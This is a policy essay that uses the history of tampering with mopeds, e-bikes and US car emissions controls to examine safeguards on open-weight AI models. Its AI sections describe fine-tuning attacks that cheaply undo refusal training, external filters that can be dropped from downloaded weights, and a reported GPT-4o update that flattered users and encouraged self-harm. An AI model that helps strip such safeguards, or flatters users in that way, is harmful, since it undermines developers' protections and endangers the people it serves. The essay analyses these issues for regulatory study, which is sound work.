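# What owner tampering with regulated products teaches about safeguards on open-weight AI models

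## Owner tampering, manufacturer duties and released model weights

Owner tampering happens when a product's owner, or someone working for the owner, defeats a limit that the law required the product to have. A common example is the European moped, which may go no faster than 45 km/h. Many mopeds have engines that could push them past that speed, so the maker fits a limiter, such as a narrowed exhaust or an electronic setting, and some owners remove it.

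Something similar happens to AI models. Some developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into a company's network, and then publish it for anyone to download. A user can train the downloaded model a little further on examples in which such requests are answered, and it will then answer them. The law set the moped's top speed, whereas developers have often chosen to add refusals themselves, but the practical difficulty is much the same because the maker no longer controls the product after handing it over.

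Governments have dealt for decades with owners who tamper with mopeds, and with similar problems in cars, trucks and radio equipment. They typically impose a manufacturer duty, which legally requires the maker to design the product so that owners cannot easily remove a required limit.

### What a certificate is worth after the sale

Vehicles in Europe reach the market through type approval, the official certification of a product model before sale, based on tests of a sample. The maker presents a vehicle for testing. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 44/2014* (2014), which sets the technical rules for mopeds and other light vehicles, the approval authority carries out or watches the tests, or authorises a technical service to do so. If the vehicle passes, the maker may sell others of the same type.

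The authority has examined only a few vehicles, so its findings apply to all of them only if two further things are true. Each vehicle that leaves the factory has to match the sample, which the regulation calls conformity of production, and an authority can check that by auditing the factory. Each vehicle then has to keep matching the sample in its owner's hands for as long as it runs.

Legislators let people ride mopeds at a younger age, and with a lesser licence, than motorcycles because mopeds are slow. The maker chose the brakes for a slow vehicle, and the noise and exhaust figures come from tests with the limiter in place. All of these decisions depend on a top speed that is no longer correct once the owner removes the limiter, even though the paperwork still matches the frame.

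A developer's safety tests have the same weakness, because they measure the model as it was on the day of upload. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, therefore calls for worst-case assessments that cover what a published model can do after someone maliciously retrains it.

### Four kinds of measure

A government that wants products to stay as they were certified can put duties on the manufacturer, ban tampering, ban the sale of the means to tamper, or inspect products in use. Governments usually combine these approaches. European law on light vehicles uses all four, so it shows how they differ.

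The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 168/2013* (2013) requires makers of mopeds and most motorcycles to build in features against changes that would raise torque, power or top speed above the figures established at type approval. Makers must "endeavour, through the use of best engineering practice" to make harmful modifications technically impossible, and the Commission defines anti-tampering measures as preventing such changes "as far as possible". The law therefore requires tamper resistance, which is a matter of degree and depends on how much time, money, skill or damage it takes to remove a limit. Placing this duty on makers suits regulators because there are few makers and many owners, and every maker already needs the authority's approval. However, a maker gains little from strong tamper resistance if its customers want the extra speed.

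Locks also hinder people who only want to repair a product. The European Commission accepted in the recitals to its regulation that restrictions on tampering should not obstruct owners' servicing and maintenance. The same tension exists with AI, because researchers and businesses download models to modify them.

A ban on tampering applies to whoever alters the product. European law lets owners modify a moped's engine, even to make it faster, as long as the vehicle then meets the requirements of its original category or of the new category the change puts it in. Such a rule is easy to write but hard to enforce, because the authorities must find individual owners who make the changes in private and whose vehicles look much the same afterwards.

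Bans on selling the means of tampering target the aftermarket, the trade in parts, software and services for products already sold. The European Parliament and Council explained in a recital that parts fitted after the sale should not undo what the regulation set out to achieve. The Commission's rules therefore hold makers of spare parts to the same standard as makers of vehicles, so a moped with a replacement exhaust has to pass the same tests as one with the original. Sellers are easier to find than tamperers because they have to advertise. But many of the goods also have honest uses. For example, an engine control unit is the computer that sets fuel, ignition and emissions controls in a modern engine, and a cable that lets a mechanic read its fault codes may also let someone rewrite its settings.

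Inspection checks the product in its actual state, at the roadside, in a periodic test or through market surveillance. Europe strengthened it after the Volkswagen affair. Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with defeat devices, which are parts or software that disable emissions controls, whether the manufacturer fits them or an owner buys them later. Approval tests before sale had not exposed them. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) recounts that a new EU regulation, which applied from September 2020, gave both national authorities and the European Commission the power to run compliance checks. Without inspection, nobody can reliably tell whether the other measures work. Inspection depends on being able to find the product, which is easy with cars because they have number plates and use public roads.

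### Four questions for each case

The evidence comes from five historical cases: European mopeds, carburettors and fuel fillers on American cars, emissions controls on American diesel pickups, engine software, and the firmware of Wi-Fi routers and drones. For each, we examine what was locked, what it cost to remove the lock, who removed it, and whether tampering fell.

Two products can pass the same test for different reasons, so it matters what the maker locked. One engine may barely reach 45 km/h, while a stronger one is held to that speed by a limiter. Both comply, but only the stronger engine has a limiter that an owner would gain speed by removing. AI safeguards differ in a similar way, since a model may lack some dangerous knowledge or may have it and decline to give it out.

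Removing a safeguard can take money, time and skill, and can cause damage. The first person to work out how to defeat a lock may need a lot of money, time and skill, while someone following their instructions may need almost none, so measuring the first person's effort badly overstates what later owners face. It therefore matters who does the removal. If owners have to drill out the lock themselves, it stops anyone who lacks a drill or the nerve to use one. When a garage or mail-order firm does the work, the owner's skill no longer matters, and a regulator has a business to pursue.

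Whether tampering fell is the hardest of the four to establish. Owners who tamper at home don't report it, so the counts come from roadside checks, surveys, or sales records seized from sellers. A drop in detected cases can mean less tampering, fewer inspections, or tampering that is harder to detect. A fall that follows a new design rule may also have another cause, such as a change in what customers want to buy.

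### What a weight file contains

To run a language model, software splits the user's text into short pieces, converts them into numbers, and puts the numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for each piece of text that might come next. The weights are the learned numbers used in the multiplications, and they determine the model's behaviour. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's computers, and users send their requests there.

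The download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, offers 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, these numbers would fill 5.6 terabytes. The model's knowledge and its refusals both come from the same numbers, which contain no list of forbidden requests and no line that a user could delete to switch the refusals off.

Those numbers start out random. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict what comes next in huge quantities of text, and adjusts the weights after each prediction to make the model slightly better at it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that has learned much of what its training text contained, including the dangerous parts.

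Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. It can make a model politer or better at reading X-rays. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is a further-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, for instance by showing it many such requests, each followed by a refusal.

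A safeguard is anything built into a model to stop harmful use. Refusal training is one kind, but a developer can also try to weaken the dangerous ability itself. Moonshot said it had done this to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the model's weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Refusal training adjusts a model's weights, and anyone who holds the weights can reverse the adjustment by training the model on examples in which harmful requests get helpful answers. This is called a fine-tuning attack, and it can be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data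 will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the work onerous, which is roughly the standard European law sets for mopeds.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that running and fine-tuning the very largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now limits this kind of misuse mainly to well-resourced actors. It adds that anyone who does manage it can pass the altered model on, so a single modification may serve many users.

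### Why filters stay behind

Companies that run closed models supplement training with filters, which are separate programs that read the user's request or the model's answer and block what looks harmful. The companies also watch for patterns of abuse and ban users. The filters, monitoring and bans work because every request passes through the company's own computers.

Someone who has downloaded the weights can run them on any machine, with any software. If the developer supplied a filter alongside the weights, this person can leave it out, which requires no skill in machine learning and no breaking of any protection. Casper and colleagues call such outside tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that monitoring, filters and bans all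 require control over access, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the weights.

A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up the chance to correct a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering it, but copies already downloaded would remain in use. A car maker that discovers a fault can at least write to the registered owners.

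How much this matters depends partly on how good the published models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The lag in cybersecurity was longer, at six to seven months in October 2026, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of the research group Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) cautions that some of the underlying scores rest on only a few tests.

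A government worried about such models might well impose the manufacturer duty and require developers to publish only models whose safeguards users cannot easily remove. Did owners tamper less when regulators required something similar of the makers of mopeds, cars and radios? If so, would the same happen with model weights, which have no number plate, which anyone can copy, and which the developer can never recall?

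## European rules against tuning mopeds and electric bicycles

The European moped rules come close to a direct test of the manufacturer duty, because the law that introduced them also required the European Commission to study whether they worked. The study could not establish whether tampering had risen or fallen, but it explained in some detail how owners and parts dealers got around the rules.

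### How makers limit a moped's speed

A petrol moped has an engine of no more than 50 cubic centimetres. The moped's speed depends on how much air and fuel enter the engine, when the spark ignites them, how easily the exhaust gas escapes, and how the transmission turns engine speed into wheel speed. A maker can limit the speed at any of these points.

The simplest limiter is a throttle stop, which keeps the throttle from opening fully and so limits the air reaching the engine. Dittmar, Melz and colleagues (2003), in *Anti Tampering Devices relating to Two or Three Wheeled Motor Vehicles*, examined a large motorcycle whose throttle stop was a screw in the carburettor that an owner could remove without special tools. Another limiter is a narrowed exhaust, which slows the burnt gas on its way out and leaves less room for fresh air and fuel.

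Many scooters have a continuously variable transmission, in which a belt connects two pairs of discs. As the discs in one pair move closer together, the belt climbs towards their rim, which works like changing up a gear. A spacer ring between the discs stops them from closing completely, so the scooter can't reach its highest gear. The ignition map is a set of stored values that sets when the electronics fire the spark at each engine speed. A maker can have the spark fire late, or not at all, above a certain engine speed.

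Makers fit limiters partly because they sell the same machine in countries with different speed limits and licence classes. Dittmar and colleagues point out that a buyer who knows that a faster version is sold abroad may see no danger in removing the limiter, since the brakes and frame evidently cope with the higher speed. They also cite earlier research in which only about half the owners of restricted mopeds accepted the restriction.

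### What Chapter 7 demanded

Chapter 7 of *Directive 97/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1997) set out the anti-tampering rules, which member states had to apply from 17 June 1999. The rules covered two-wheeled mopeds and light motorcycles (up to 125 cubic centimetres and 11 kilowatts) and placed almost no requirements on larger motorcycles.

Much of the chapter was meant to stop makers from relying on a single part that an owner could remove or swap. It allowed a moped's top speed to rise by no more than 5 km/h if an owner fitted the cylinder and piston, carburettor, intake pipe or exhaust from another of the maker's models. The maker had to declare that changes to the ignition and fuel supply would raise top speed by no more than the same amount. Removing the air filter was allowed to raise top speed by no more than 10%.

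Makers had to meet a further list of requirements only where this was needed to keep the effect of tampering within the 5 km/h margin. The list banned two of the limiters that owners could most easily undo: artificial restrictions in the exhaust and any component that held the engine below full load, such as a throttle stop. A maker who used an electronic limiter had to prove to the test authorities that disconnecting it would raise the moped's speed by no more than 10%. Some items were very specific. For example, the gasket under the cylinder head could be no more than 1.3 millimetres thick, and turning a two-stroke engine's piston back to front was not allowed to improve its performance.

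For light motorcycles, the directive did allow a deliberate restriction in the air intake, as long as removing it caused serious damage. One permitted design was a hardened steel sleeve inside the intake. If the sleeve sat in a separate pipe, the maker had to attach the pipe with bolts that only authorised distributors had the tools to undo, or with shear bolts, whose heads snap off during tightening and leave nothing for a spanner to grip. Any attempt to remove or alter the sleeve had to either destroy it or stop the engine from working properly until someone restored the approved parts.

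Other provisions were meant to help the police detect swapped parts. The maker had to mark a dozen parts, from the air filter to the sprockets, with codes at least 2.5 millimetres high. A control plate on the vehicle, at least 60 by 40 millimetres, listed those codes and the number of teeth on each sprocket. An officer could spot a swapped part at the roadside without measuring the moped's speed. The plate did not help officers detect a change inside a part, such as a new ignition setting, because the code on the outside stayed the same.

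### The Commission's evaluation

The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission three years from June 1999 to study whether these measures were "appropriate, inadequate or too extreme". The Commission hired TÜV Nord, a German company that tests and inspects vehicles. Its team, led by Dittmar, delivered the report in December 2003, about 18 months late.

The team had planned to analyse questionnaire answers statistically but received too few. Only 26% of the vehicle makers took part, although these included all the important ones and accounted for about 90% of the EU market. Of 88 makers and dealers of tuning parts, 18 responded and only eight filled in the form correctly. Of 33 contacts at approval authorities, four replied, two of them with relevant information. Of 108 technical services that test vehicles for approval, 22 replied, and the team could use four of the replies.

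Dittmar and colleagues suspected that the parts dealers feared stricter laws. A third of the dealers questioned said they sold no parts that were illegal on public roads, but some who said so by telephone listed such parts in their catalogues. According to the eight completed forms, about 10% of sales were not road-legal. The team thought 50% was more realistic for moped parts. That estimate is also uncertain, because it came largely from catalogues and websites, which show what dealers offer rather than what they sell.

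The team had no new count of tampered mopeds, so it had to rely on older literature. Estimates from the 1980s ranged from 2% to 95% of all mopeds, which is too wide a range to be of much use to a regulator. Various police checks had found tampering in 10% to 60% of vehicles, with an average of about 50%. The team thought this average was possibly still correct in 2003.

Its most recent figures came from the Netherlands, where spot checks around Utrecht and Rotterdam found that about 30% of the vehicles tested could go well above their permitted speed. The team received estimates of 70% to 75% for Amsterdam. Some vehicles with an approved output of only 0.9 kilowatts could exceed 100 km/h after tuning. The gap between the cities may be due more to the method than to differences between riders, because the Amsterdam figure was an estimate and the other came from checks. Even the checks probably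 overstated the problem, since the police tended to stop only vehicles that looked or sounded suspicious.

Dittmar and colleagues could not tell whether tampering had increased or decreased since the directive came into force. Nobody had collected earlier statistics to compare against. Few vehicles on the road had yet been approved under the new rules. Europe had 13.6 million mopeds in use in 2000, and riders registered only about 1.1 million new ones that year. The investigations the team knew of had also never recorded whether a tampered vehicle had been approved under the directive. Without that information, even a large, careful roadside survey could not have shown whether the new mopeds were harder to tune than the old ones.

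New moped registrations also fell from 1.45 million in 1999 to 0.71 million in 2001, so the number of freshly tuned mopeds could have dropped sharply even if the rules had no effect. The team recommended identical spot checks across the EU from 2004 to 2009, comparing vehicles first registered before and after 17 June 1999. These checks would have provided the missing comparison but still left the study without a baseline.

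### How tampering got round the rules

There was better evidence on how people evaded Chapter 7 than on how many did. The makers' answers, which covered 288 vehicle types, showed that they used only the measures the directive listed, and only on the classes of vehicle it covered. Of the roughly 700 types approved by the end of 2002, 362 fell outside those classes. The team invited each maker to suggest further protections, but hardly any did. The team thought that makers of vehicles and parts tended to follow a directive's wording rather than its purpose, and that the authorities could not refuse approval to a product that met the wording.

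Tampering then moved to parts the list did not cover properly, above all the electronics. One moped device, connected between an engine sensor and the original ignition, changed the timing of the spark. Its seller advertised it "for racing only" but offered both a normal and a tuned mode. Another device, the Speed-Controller, could raise a moped's top speed from 25 to 45 km/h by reprogramming its electronics, and users could operate it with a Game Boy handheld console. Its manufacturer described it as a replacement for older conversion kits, which broke the new rules because they used throttle stops and mechanical restrictions. In at least this case, a ban on crude mechanical limiters encouraged a product that made the speed limit easier to change.

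Chapter 7 probably did not cause the whole shift. Makers were fitting more electronics anyway, and car owners had long been reprogramming their engines even though they had no comparable rules to avoid. But a list of protected parts goes out of date as the product changes, and this one barely covered the part that increasingly determined the engine's performance.

The same change in engine design also led owners to give up some older kinds of tampering, because they gained nothing from them. Makers told Dittmar and colleagues that fitting different carburettor jets, removing the air filter or replacing the camshaft generally no longer improved performance, because the electronic ignition largely controlled the engine. Polishing the ports, the passages through which gas enters and leaves the cylinder, no longer helped because they were already smooth when they left the factory. This is the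 study's clearest case of a decline in tampering, and it happened without stronger locks or more policing. However, owners still wanted faster mopeds and could buy an electronic device instead.

The European rules applied to vehicle makers, but most parts for tampering came from dealers, who could sell them lawfully because no European rule forbade it. A note that a part was for racing only did not stop customers from using it on the road. Some silencers had official approval although the owner could make them louder by turning a screw. The approval number stayed on the outside, so an officer who checked it would find nothing wrong. The team's examples were for Harley-Davidson motorcycles, which are outside the scope of Chapter 7, but the team found similar silencers on sale for every class of vehicle.

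Owners also restored their vehicles to legal condition before an inspection and tuned them again afterwards. The main evidence came from Britain, where random roadside checks found faults in about 22% of exhaust systems, far more than periodic inspections did. In Germany, where overall fault rates were similar to Britain's, TÜV Nord's inspectors recorded exhaust faults in about 1.5% of motorcycles in 2001 and 2002. The gap between the British results is strong evidence that owners restored their vehicles. Dittmar and colleagues took it as proof, but it is not quite that, because some owners repair exhausts before a test only because they are worn.

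Riders had little reason to fear the police between inspections. Officers in several countries told the team they found tampered vehicles only when the rider had committed some other offence, or when the speed or noise was obvious. Some saw no point in looking for tampering as long as nobody else was in direct danger. The team therefore recommended more spot checks, along with compulsory motorcycle inspections every two years. TÜV Nord had a commercial interest in compulsory inspections, since it inspected about 170,000 motorcycles a year, but its own evidence showed that inspections by appointment would miss much of the tampering.

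The vehicle makers, by contrast, said the existing design rules were sufficient and blamed the businesses that made and sold tuning parts. They wanted governments to regulate that trade more strictly, perhaps by banning the sale of kits, and to check more vehicles on the road. The makers had an obvious interest in rules that applied to other businesses, but they also had a point, since a new lock helps little if a dealer can legally sell the means to defeat it. Still, the tuning trade depended on the makers' own decision to build engines that could go much faster than the law allowed and then restrict them.

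### The rules that replaced Chapter 7

The Commission next asked TRL, a British transport research company, which kinds of tampering did the most harm and which measures would be worth their cost. In *Tampering prevention in L-category vehicle approval legislation*, Nathanson, McCarthy and colleagues (2012) ranked the ways of tampering with mopeds, motorcycles, tricycles and light four-wheeled vehicles, adapting a method that engineers use to rank the ways a machine can fail. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, then tested 16 vehicles with and without tampering, and the researchers used the measured emissions, noise and safety to correct the ranking.

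TRL used these results to estimate the break-even value of preventing each kind of tampering, which is the most a measure could cost without exceeding its benefit. It identified several areas of vehicle design where protection might pay for itself. This is a sensible way to decide what to protect, but the estimates are for measures that succeed and don't establish whether owners could get round them.

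A JRC paper, *Unregulated pollutants from tampered two-wheelers* (2016), reports emissions from five mopeds and four motorcycles run through standard driving cycles on a test stand, before and after researchers tampered with them. In the worst cases, emissions of unburnt hydrocarbons rose to 27 times the original level and carbon monoxide to 15 times. Nitrogen oxides at most doubled. The effects varied widely between vehicles and pollutants, but most were for the worse. If a few tuned mopeds can pollute that heavily, even a low rate of tampering matters.

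The rules under Regulation 168/2013, which have applied since 2016, dealt with many of the gaps that TÜV Nord had found. The European Commission extended the anti-tampering requirements to all light vehicles except the most powerful motorcycles and three-wheelers. It replaced the 5 km/h allowance for swapped parts with the ordinary tolerances for vehicles leaving the factory. Mopeds now needed the kind of intake pipe that light motorcycles could already use, with a built-in restriction that nobody could alter without wrecking the pipe or disabling the engine. Makers also had to promise not to sell interchangeable parts that would raise performance above the limit for the vehicle's class.

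The biggest addition concerned electronics. Makers have to show that modifying or disconnecting an electronic limiter will not increase performance, whereas the earlier rules allowed an increase of up to 10%. Owners must not be able to change the stored settings without specialised tools and procedures, so a maker might seal the computer's case or embed its components in resin. If the software is reprogrammable, the vehicle should accept changes only after contact with the maker's remote computer, which independent repairers must also be able to access. The restriction therefore depends on the maker controlling who may reprogram the vehicle, even after the sale.

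A later amendment dealt with scooter transmissions. Makers must either secure the cover with at least two shear bolts or ensure it opens only with special tools, and removing the spacer rings may raise the top speed by no more than 10%. The Commission also limited how far makers may restrict a powerful motorcycle to suit a less experienced rider's licence. For example, a version restricted to 35 kilowatts may not come from a model with more than 70 kilowatts. This rule limits what the owner can gain by removing the restriction, rather than making the restriction harder to remove.

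In 2025 the Commission added a United Nations regulation on cyber security to the requirements for these vehicles, except those designed to be pedalled. The evidence for many of the older mechanical rules, however, had not improved. In the memorandum to its draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No …/* (2013), the Commission said it had carried over many technical details from the earlier directives and considered an impact assessment of them unnecessary. Ten years earlier, its contractor had been unable to say whether those directives had reduced tampering.

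Later figures do not reliably show how many mopeds were tampered with either. In 2016 the Dutch Labour Party asked 96 registered moped dealers to make a 25 km/h moped go faster. According to DutchNews.nl's *Moped dealers should be charged over souped-up scooters*, 74 agreed without hesitation, even though members of the Dutch motor trade association had signed a code against such work in 2004. The survey shows how easily an owner could get the work done and how little the voluntary code achieved, but it did not measure how common tampering was. One of the party's members of parliament claimed that 80% of mopeds in Amsterdam could exceed the speed limit for cycle paths.

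In *Riding safely with road-safe motorcycles*, the German inspection company DEKRA likewise calls the share of illegally modified two-wheelers conspicuously high without giving a number. Routine inspection remains uneven. European law sets minimum standards for how often and how thoroughly countries test other vehicles, but leaves them more discretion over motorcycles (Council of the EU, 2025). None of this shows whether the stricter rules of 2016 reduced tampering.

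### Electric bicycles

The same contest has since spread to electric bicycles. The EU's moped regulation does not cover a bicycle whose motor has a continuous output of at most 250 watts, helps only while the rider pedals and cuts out by 25 km/h. Its maker needs no type approval and its rider needs no licence. Germany had more than 11 million e-bikes by the end of 2023, according to its bicycle industry association, ZIV (2025).

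The German industry began with a voluntary promise in 2016, when ZIV and its member companies undertook to make tampering technically harder and to warn customers about the risks. They also worked to get requirements for detecting and preventing tampering into the 2017 version of EN 15194, the European standard for e-bikes. In 2023 a further technical specification added reproducible tests of anti-tampering measures. These tests are better than leaving each manufacturer to judge its own protections, because different laboratories can try the same attacks and compare the results.

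Many e-bikes measure speed with a sensor that counts wheel turns. A tuning kit can sit between the sensor and the motor and pass on only half the turns, so the motor keeps assisting at 40 km/h while its electronics register 20. A drive system can detect crude tampering like this by comparing the reported speed with other readings, such as pedaling speed, and can then reduce or cut the assistance. A kit maker can respond by supplying false speeds that fit the other readings better. This exchange can continue for a long time, and the kit maker can buy each new drive system and take as long as needed to study it.

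In January 2025, nearly nine years after the industry's promise, ZIV reported that sellers were offering many tuning kits at very low prices and that riders were using them. The kits were mechanical, electronic or purely software. ZIV did not estimate how many riders had tuned their bikes, so its report shows that kits were still on sale after the new standard but not whether tampering had become more or less common.

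German law already treats riders severely. A tuned e-bike counts as a motor vehicle, so riding it on a public road without the right licence and insurance can be a crime. The rider may also be liable after an accident that someone else caused. Workshops refuse to repair tuned bikes because they might become liable, and dealers who sell or fit the kits risk prosecution for aiding an offence. But ZIV concedes that the authorities struggle to enforce the ban on using tuned bikes, and the German Road Safety Council found that many riders do not know the consequences.

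ZIV therefore wants the government to act against the sellers, much as the moped makers did in 2003. It proposed that Germany either require official approval for parts that affect the speed limiter or ban the advertising and sale of software and electronics designed to defeat it. France already bans advertising and selling such products, but ZIV gives no figures on whether French riders tune their bikes any less.

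## Sealed carburettors and narrow fuel fillers in American cars

European law required moped makers to prevent tampering as far as possible but set no measurable standard, whereas American regulators set one for carburettor seals. From the 1981 model year, a seal counted as adequate if getting past it took more than half an hour or cost more than $20. If the seal was weaker, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which certifies new cars for sale in the United States, could test the car at settings an owner might choose instead of the one the maker recommended. American cars also had a much simpler safeguard, a narrow fuel filler meant to keep out leaded petrol. Many drivers got past it until leaded petrol disappeared.

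### What owners and mechanics changed

A carburettor mixes petrol with air before it enters the engine, and the proportions largely determine what the exhaust contains. In a typical petrol engine, carbon monoxide and unburnt hydrocarbons are lowest at about 16 parts of air to one of fuel, while power is greatest at about 13.5 to one (Johnson 1988, in *Automotive Emissions*). A richer mixture, which contains more fuel, can therefore increase both power and carbon monoxide emissions.

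The idle mixture screw sets these proportions when the engine is running but the car is standing still. A mechanic could turn it with a screwdriver, and often did so just to make a rough engine run more smoothly. When the EPA investigated why 1975 cars were failing emissions tests, it found that the typical failing car emitted a lot of carbon monoxide. It suspected the idle mixture and the choke, which enriches the mixture in a cold engine. The EPA's *The effects of emission control system malfunctions or maladjustments on exhaust emissions* notes that both were easy to reach and adjust on most cars.

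From 1975 many new cars also had a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust whose coating helps burn off the remaining carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Some owners removed it or disconnected other emissions controls, hoping for better performance. *Tampering with auto emissions*, an article in the magazine *Environment Midwest*, describes this hope as mistaken. Cars with malfunctioning controls emitted 400% to 800% more than cars with working converters, according to *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985), an article in the agency's own magazine, *EPA Journal*.

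Owners could ruin a converter without touching it, by filling the tank with leaded petrol. Refiners added lead because it was a cheap way to raise octane, the fuel's resistance to knocking, but lead poisons the catalyst. The EPA ran five cars on one tank of leaded petrol each for *Casual misfueling of catalyst equipped vehicles*. Average hydrocarbon emissions rose to about 3.4 times their original level and carbon monoxide to about twice. The cars partly recovered over the next three tanks of unleaded. After the testers repeated the whole sequence, hydrocarbons were still at 2.1 times the original level and carbon monoxide at 1.25 times.

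The EPA found in other tests that continued use of leaded petrol did permanent damage. *Misfueling emissions of three-way catalyst vehicles* reports on 29 cars that were each run on four to twelve tanks of leaded petrol. Emissions depended mainly on how much lead had passed through the engine, and less on how quickly, so a driver who bought leaded petrol occasionally would eventually do much of the damage that a regular user did.

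Drivers bought leaded petrol mainly because it was cheaper. In 1985 regular leaded cost seven cents a gallon less than regular unleaded, which saved about a dollar on a 15-gallon tank. A new converter could cost $300, the saving on more than 4,000 gallons. EPA Journal estimated that misfuelling cost the owner about 19 cents a gallon in lost performance and extra maintenance. Drivers saw the saving every time they filled up, but the repair bills came later and did not identify lead as the cause. Many drivers also believed that even recent engines needed lead to run well.

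### Cars that passed only in the laboratory

The EPA certified cars by testing prototypes that the makers had maintained exactly on schedule and set to their own specifications. *Better Enforcement of Car Emission Standards* (1979), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), cites an EPA estimate that about 80% of the 100 million cars on American roads exceeded the federal limits. It also reports that generally more than half did so within a year of manufacture.

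The agency attributed 47% of the failures to maladjusted engine settings and 18% to tampering, which meant removing or disabling emissions controls. It attributed another 25% to leaded petrol, improper use and parts that wore out early, 7% to neglected maintenance, and only 3% to poor design or manufacture.

A contractor's study of 300 cars from the 1975 and 1976 model years supports this diagnosis. Only 42% met the limits as their owners handed them over. After mechanics corrected wrong settings and restored disabled parts, 73% passed, and after further repairs and a tune-up, 81% did. Most of the cars could meet the standard once repaired, so stricter tests of well-kept prototypes would have missed the problem.

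The EPA first tried to hold a manufacturer responsible for maladjustment after the sale. It ordered one company to recall some of its 1975 cars, which owners and garages had maladjusted, because the company should have foreseen that its adjustment procedures would lead to this. An administrative judge upheld the order in February 1978, but the company planned to contest the decision. Owners brought back only about 65% of recalled cars, so even a successful recall missed some.

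A rule that applied before the sale avoided that difficulty. The EPA had proposed one by 1977, when it published C. E. Burke Engineering Services' *Assessment of a proposed EPA regulation which would reduce carburetor adjustability*. According to GAO, the makers objected that such a rule would complicate certification, manufacture and servicing and cause more disputes with the agency. The EPA went ahead with the rule in 1979.

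### The half-hour and $20 test

The rule is still in the Code of Federal Regulations, in a section titled *Adjustable parameters*. The settings it covers may include the idle mixture, the choke, and any setting new since the previous model year that someone can physically change in a way that may significantly affect emissions. The EPA can add older settings, but it has to notify the maker by 1 September two calendar years before the model year and leave enough time to develop a remedy.

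A setting belongs on the list if it is likely to differ from the recommended value in cars on the road. To judge this, the maker considers how hard and expensive the setting is to reach, whether reaching it damages the car, how changing it affects performance, and evidence from similar cars already in use. The effect on performance matters because it can give owners a reason to change the setting.

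The next question is whether the setting is adequately sealed. The maker can establish this for any setting by showing that changing it takes more than half an hour or costs more than $20 in 1978 dollars (roughly $100 in 2026). A 40-minute job that costs nothing is therefore difficult enough to qualify.

The regulation also describes designs that may qualify. A maker can sink the idle mixture screw into the carburettor casting and cover it with lead or hard plastic, provided nobody can reach it with simple tools within the time and cost limits. Rivets, welds or one-way screws can hold the cover over the choke spring. Where a mechanic could change a setting by bending a part, the maker can use spring steel or plastic that returns to its original shape. The maker can also coat circuit boards in epoxy resin.

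Some makers may prefer a stop, which limits how far a mechanic can turn a screw. A stop is adequate if forcing it with a screwdriver, pliers or ordinary spanners would cause significant and costly damage, take more than half an hour or cost more than $20.

A seal or stop that passes these tests can still lose its status if the maker's own service manuals or bulletins describe a routine procedure for getting past it, or if surveillance data indicate that people are likely to get past it, even if the maker's demonstration suggested otherwise. The second provision matters more because it covers seals that become easy to defeat once instructions have spread between garages.

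How the EPA tests the car depends on whether the setting has an adequate seal. If it does, the certification test covers only the factory setting and the small variations normal in production. If it doesn't, the test range includes every setting up to the nearest adequate stop. This wider range covers the most harmful state the owner could readily put the car in. The Singapore Consensus recommends this kind of worst-case test for published AI models.

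Suppose a carmaker hides the idle mixture screw behind a lead plug, and a mechanic needs 50 minutes to take the carburettor off the engine, drill out the plug and put everything back. The seal passes, and the EPA tests the car with the screw where the factory left it. If the maker instead fits a plastic cap that lets the screw turn only a little, and a mechanic can pull the cap off with pliers in a minute, the cap fails. The test range then extends to wherever the screw itself stops turning, and the car has to stay within the carbon monoxide limit even at the richest mixture. The lead plug would also stop qualifying if the maker's workshop manual later explained how to drill it out.

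The maker can therefore either make a setting hard to change or build an engine that stays clean at any setting. The Chapter 7 rules for mopeds offered some of the same choice, but through a long list of parts, whereas the American rule could apply to a setting nobody had thought of in 1979.

Originally the EPA decided which settings to test and whether the seals were adequate. Under the current regulation the maker decides, using "good engineering judgment", and tells the agency before testing. The EPA can overrule the maker, run the tests at settings it chooses and reject results from tests that didn't follow its decision. The maker then has 30 days to ask for a hearing.

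Half an hour is a weak requirement. It is adequate for the idle mixture, because a mechanic gains little from changing the setting and has other cars waiting, but a teenager who wants another 20 km/h from a moped will willingly spend a whole Saturday on it. The surveillance provision allows for such determined tampering in principle, but only if someone inspects cars in use.

### Sealed Buicks in everyday use

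The best evidence that such a seal worked comes from a small EPA study in the summer of 1980, before the rule took effect. Some 1977 Buicks had left the factory with lead plugs over their idle mixture screws, while others had conventional carburettors with limiter caps that restricted how far the screws could turn. The EPA compared the two groups to help predict what would happen when seals became common.

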